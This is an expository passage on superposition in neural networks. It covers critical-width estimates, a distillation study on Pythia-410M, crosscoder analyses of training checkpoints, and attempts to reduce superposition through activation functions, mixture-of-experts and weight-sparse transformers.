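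The critical width follows from comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it exposes its reading to crosstalk from the other active features, and this cost falls as the network widens. The two become comparable at a width of order

E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features and n is the total number. With E = 50 and n = 10,000, as in these networks, this is about 265, up to a constant factor that the formula doesn't supply. Doubling the total number of features raises the value only to about 300, while doubling the number of active ones raises it to about 460. How crowded each input is therefore matters much more than how many features exist. When features differ in frequency, the transition comes at a larger width, because the rarest ones have to wait longest.

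This doesn't contradict the phase diagrams. Each feature can still be in one of two distinct states while the proportion of features in each state changes smoothly. But it does change what the transition means for interpretability. Superposition was present on both sides of the transition, and the number of features per dimension was highest near it. Widening this network past the critical width would produce more features, all still in superposition.

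Guo and colleagues also show that sparse, independent features always favour superposition in this model, for the same reason as in the two-feature case. At these networks' density of 0.005, ignoring a feature raises the loss about 200 times as much as storing it opposite another one. The phase diagram has a region without superposition, but features in language are far too rare to fall into it.

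### Distilling Pythia-410M

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) comes closest to testing the critical width in a language model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". Students usually stop improving eventually, and Sarkar and Deka propose that this happens because the student is too narrow to hold all of the teacher's features.

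They first trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-410M, which is 1,024 dimensions wide. In layer 12, 28,665 of the dictionary's 32,768 latents were in regular use, and about 218 were active at a time. Their formula, which amounts to E log(n/E) with a constant of 1, gives a critical width of 1,065. They then trained five students with as many layers as the teacher but widths of 128 to 1,024, and calculated how much the features that didn't fit should add to each student's loss.

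The table compares this prediction, multiplied by one fitted factor, with the amount by which each student's loss exceeded that of the widest student.

| Student width | Features predicted to fit | Predicted excess loss | Observed excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.713 | 0.734 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.359 | 0.422 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.100 | 0.147 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.014 | 0.066 |

The prediction is good for the narrowest student but gets worse towards the supposed critical width of 1,065, the region that matters most for a transition. The observed excess there is nearly five times the predicted excess. All five students are also narrower than 1,065, so the experiment can't show a change at that width.

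The value of 1,065 is doubtful. The feature count depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers chose, and nearly 90 percent of its latents were in use, so a larger dictionary might well have found more features. Sarkar and Deka take the result as a sign that even the teacher is slightly too narrow for its own features. But 1,065 is only 4 percent above 1,024, and the theory does not specify the constant factor. The widest student also had a loss of 0.586 relative to the teacher, and their formula attributes almost none of it to missing features.

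The researchers also did not see individual features disappear. They trained linear probes for six broad properties, such as whether a text is French or contains code, and found all of them about as easy to detect in the narrowest student as in the teacher. The probe for French was 98.9 percent accurate on the student and 99.4 percent on the teacher. Sarkar and Deka conclude that narrow students lose thousands of fine details rather than whole subjects. That is plausible, but we would expect a smooth decline in many small abilities under most explanations of why smaller models are worse.

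### Features across training checkpoints

Another approach is to look for jumps while a language model is training. The developers of some open models, including Pythia, have released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint is a poor way to track changes, because two autoencoders learn partly different latents even from identical data. A latent may therefore seem to vanish only because the next autoencoder didn't learn a matching one.

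A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. The checkpoints share each latent, but the latent has a separate vector for every checkpoint, and the length of that vector indicates how strongly the latent is present there. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies this method to activations to identify which features two checkpoints share and which belong to only one.

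He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used a crosscoder on weights instead. They studied the output layer, which has one vector per token, at 32 checkpoints of several models. In three Pythia models, the vectors reorganised most between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training. Around the same time, probes began to identify what kind of word a token was from its vector. Across 35 categories, such as animal nouns, median probe accuracy in Pythia-160M rose from 50 percent (chance) to 87 percent by the end of training. Most of the largest gains came in the first thousand steps.

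Some of these findings reflect the network, and others reflect the method used to study it. The early window is fairly secure. Of 21 dictionaries for Pythia, 20 gave the same window, and measurements made without a dictionary showed the largest movement just before it. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, a similar early peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Findings about when individual latents appear and fade are much less secure. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 percent of latents appeared early and then faded. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02 percent, so the two dictionaries would give very different counts of the features that die during training.

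The study also distinguishes what a model represents from what it can express. By step 512, a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance because its output layer had not yet learned to use this information. A model's answers can therefore improve suddenly without any sudden change in how it stores features. In small models trained for comparison, a higher learning rate for the output layer alone made its features peak earlier, with nearly the same final loss.

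None of this tests the toy model's phase changes. Every token has a vector in the output layer from the start, and the reorganisation doesn't show any feature moving from its own dimension to a shared one. No study appears to have measured such a move in a large model.

Phase changes are hard to test for in large models. The toy diagrams vary density and importance while everything else stays fixed, but in ordinary text nobody can make a feature ten times rarer without altering many others. Measuring feature dimensionality, the quantity that jumped in the toy network, requires a complete list of features. The tools can also create a false jump, because shrinkage makes an autoencoder with an L1 penalty miss any feature weaker than λ/2. If λ is 1 and a feature strengthens steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 over training, its latent stays at zero until the strength passes 0.5, and then the feature seems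 to appear suddenly.

### What it would cost to leave superposition out

Superposition is easy to remove from the toy model by adding an L1 penalty on the activity of the hidden layer, as Elhage and colleagues did. The penalty in effect removes every feature below a certain importance, and the loss goes up because the network represents fewer features. They also tried adversarial training, but the attacks had to be 80 percent as large as the inputs to eliminate superposition entirely.

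A light penalty on superposition should raise the loss very little, because training settles where slightly more or less superposition makes almost no difference to it. But removing superposition completely would take a far larger model, because many features of language occur less than once in a million tokens and each would need its own neuron. The calculation by Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Since developers can't make the features of language common, they would have to change the loss or the architecture until superposition no longer helps the model.

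Elhage and colleagues argue that a model without superposition would be useful for research even if it performed poorly. Its features would be visible, so researchers could use them to check the results of methods such as sparse autoencoders.

Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found ways to make toy networks monosemantic by giving them enough neurons for every feature and changing how training starts and proceeds. In some cases this didn't seem to hurt performance. The extra neurons are essential, but Lecomte and colleagues showed that having enough neurons doesn't by itself prevent two features from sharing a neuron by accident.

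An early attempt to avoid superposition in a language model changed the activation function. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), from much the same group at Anthropic as the toy model, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a share that is large for the biggest inputs and tiny for the rest. This weakens a feature much more when it is spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and a feature of strength 4. If the feature uses one neuron, with inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, its strength only falls to 3.8. If it is spread evenly, with inputs of 2, 2, 2 and 2, each neuron keeps a quarter of its input and the total strength falls to 1.

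The change made more neurons easy to interpret, but it also hurt performance. The researchers restored performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's output and can make very small activations matter again. They found signs that the model used this step to carry other features in superposition at low strength. Those features were harder to find than before. Having more interpretable neurons is therefore poor evidence that a layer has less superposition overall.

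### Paying only for active neurons

The case for superposition assumes that neurons are scarce, but developers pay for computation. A mixture-of-experts model can have more neurons without a proportional increase in computation, because it divides them into blocks, called experts, and runs only a few experts on each token.

Suppose a neuron responds to three features, each active on 1 percent of inputs and never together. The neuron is then active on 3 percent of inputs. Three dedicated neurons would each be active on 1 percent, so their total activity would be the same. An ordinary layer computes every neuron on every input, so the dedicated neurons need three times as much computation. If a model computed only the active neurons, the dedicated neurons would need no more computation than the shared one and would avoid its interference. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that mixture-of-experts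 models should have less superposition. They acknowledged that real experts fall well short of computing only active neurons, since a whole block has to run at once.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) partly supports the prediction. In the networks it examines, features were more often monosemantic when a smaller share of the experts was active. But it didn't find the discontinuous changes of the original phase diagrams when it varied the density or importance of features. Changing the architecture altered the diagram, as Redwood's change of activation function had. Experts may well reduce superposition, but the result gives no reason to expect it to vanish suddenly at some point.

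In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI took a more drastic approach, training small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, which these models don't have. For some simple tasks, the researchers isolated small circuits whose parts corresponded to recognisable concepts, and checked that the model depended on those circuits.

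This shows that training can make a language model's workings much easier to follow, though not that the model has no superposition left. At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while a commercial language model has billions.
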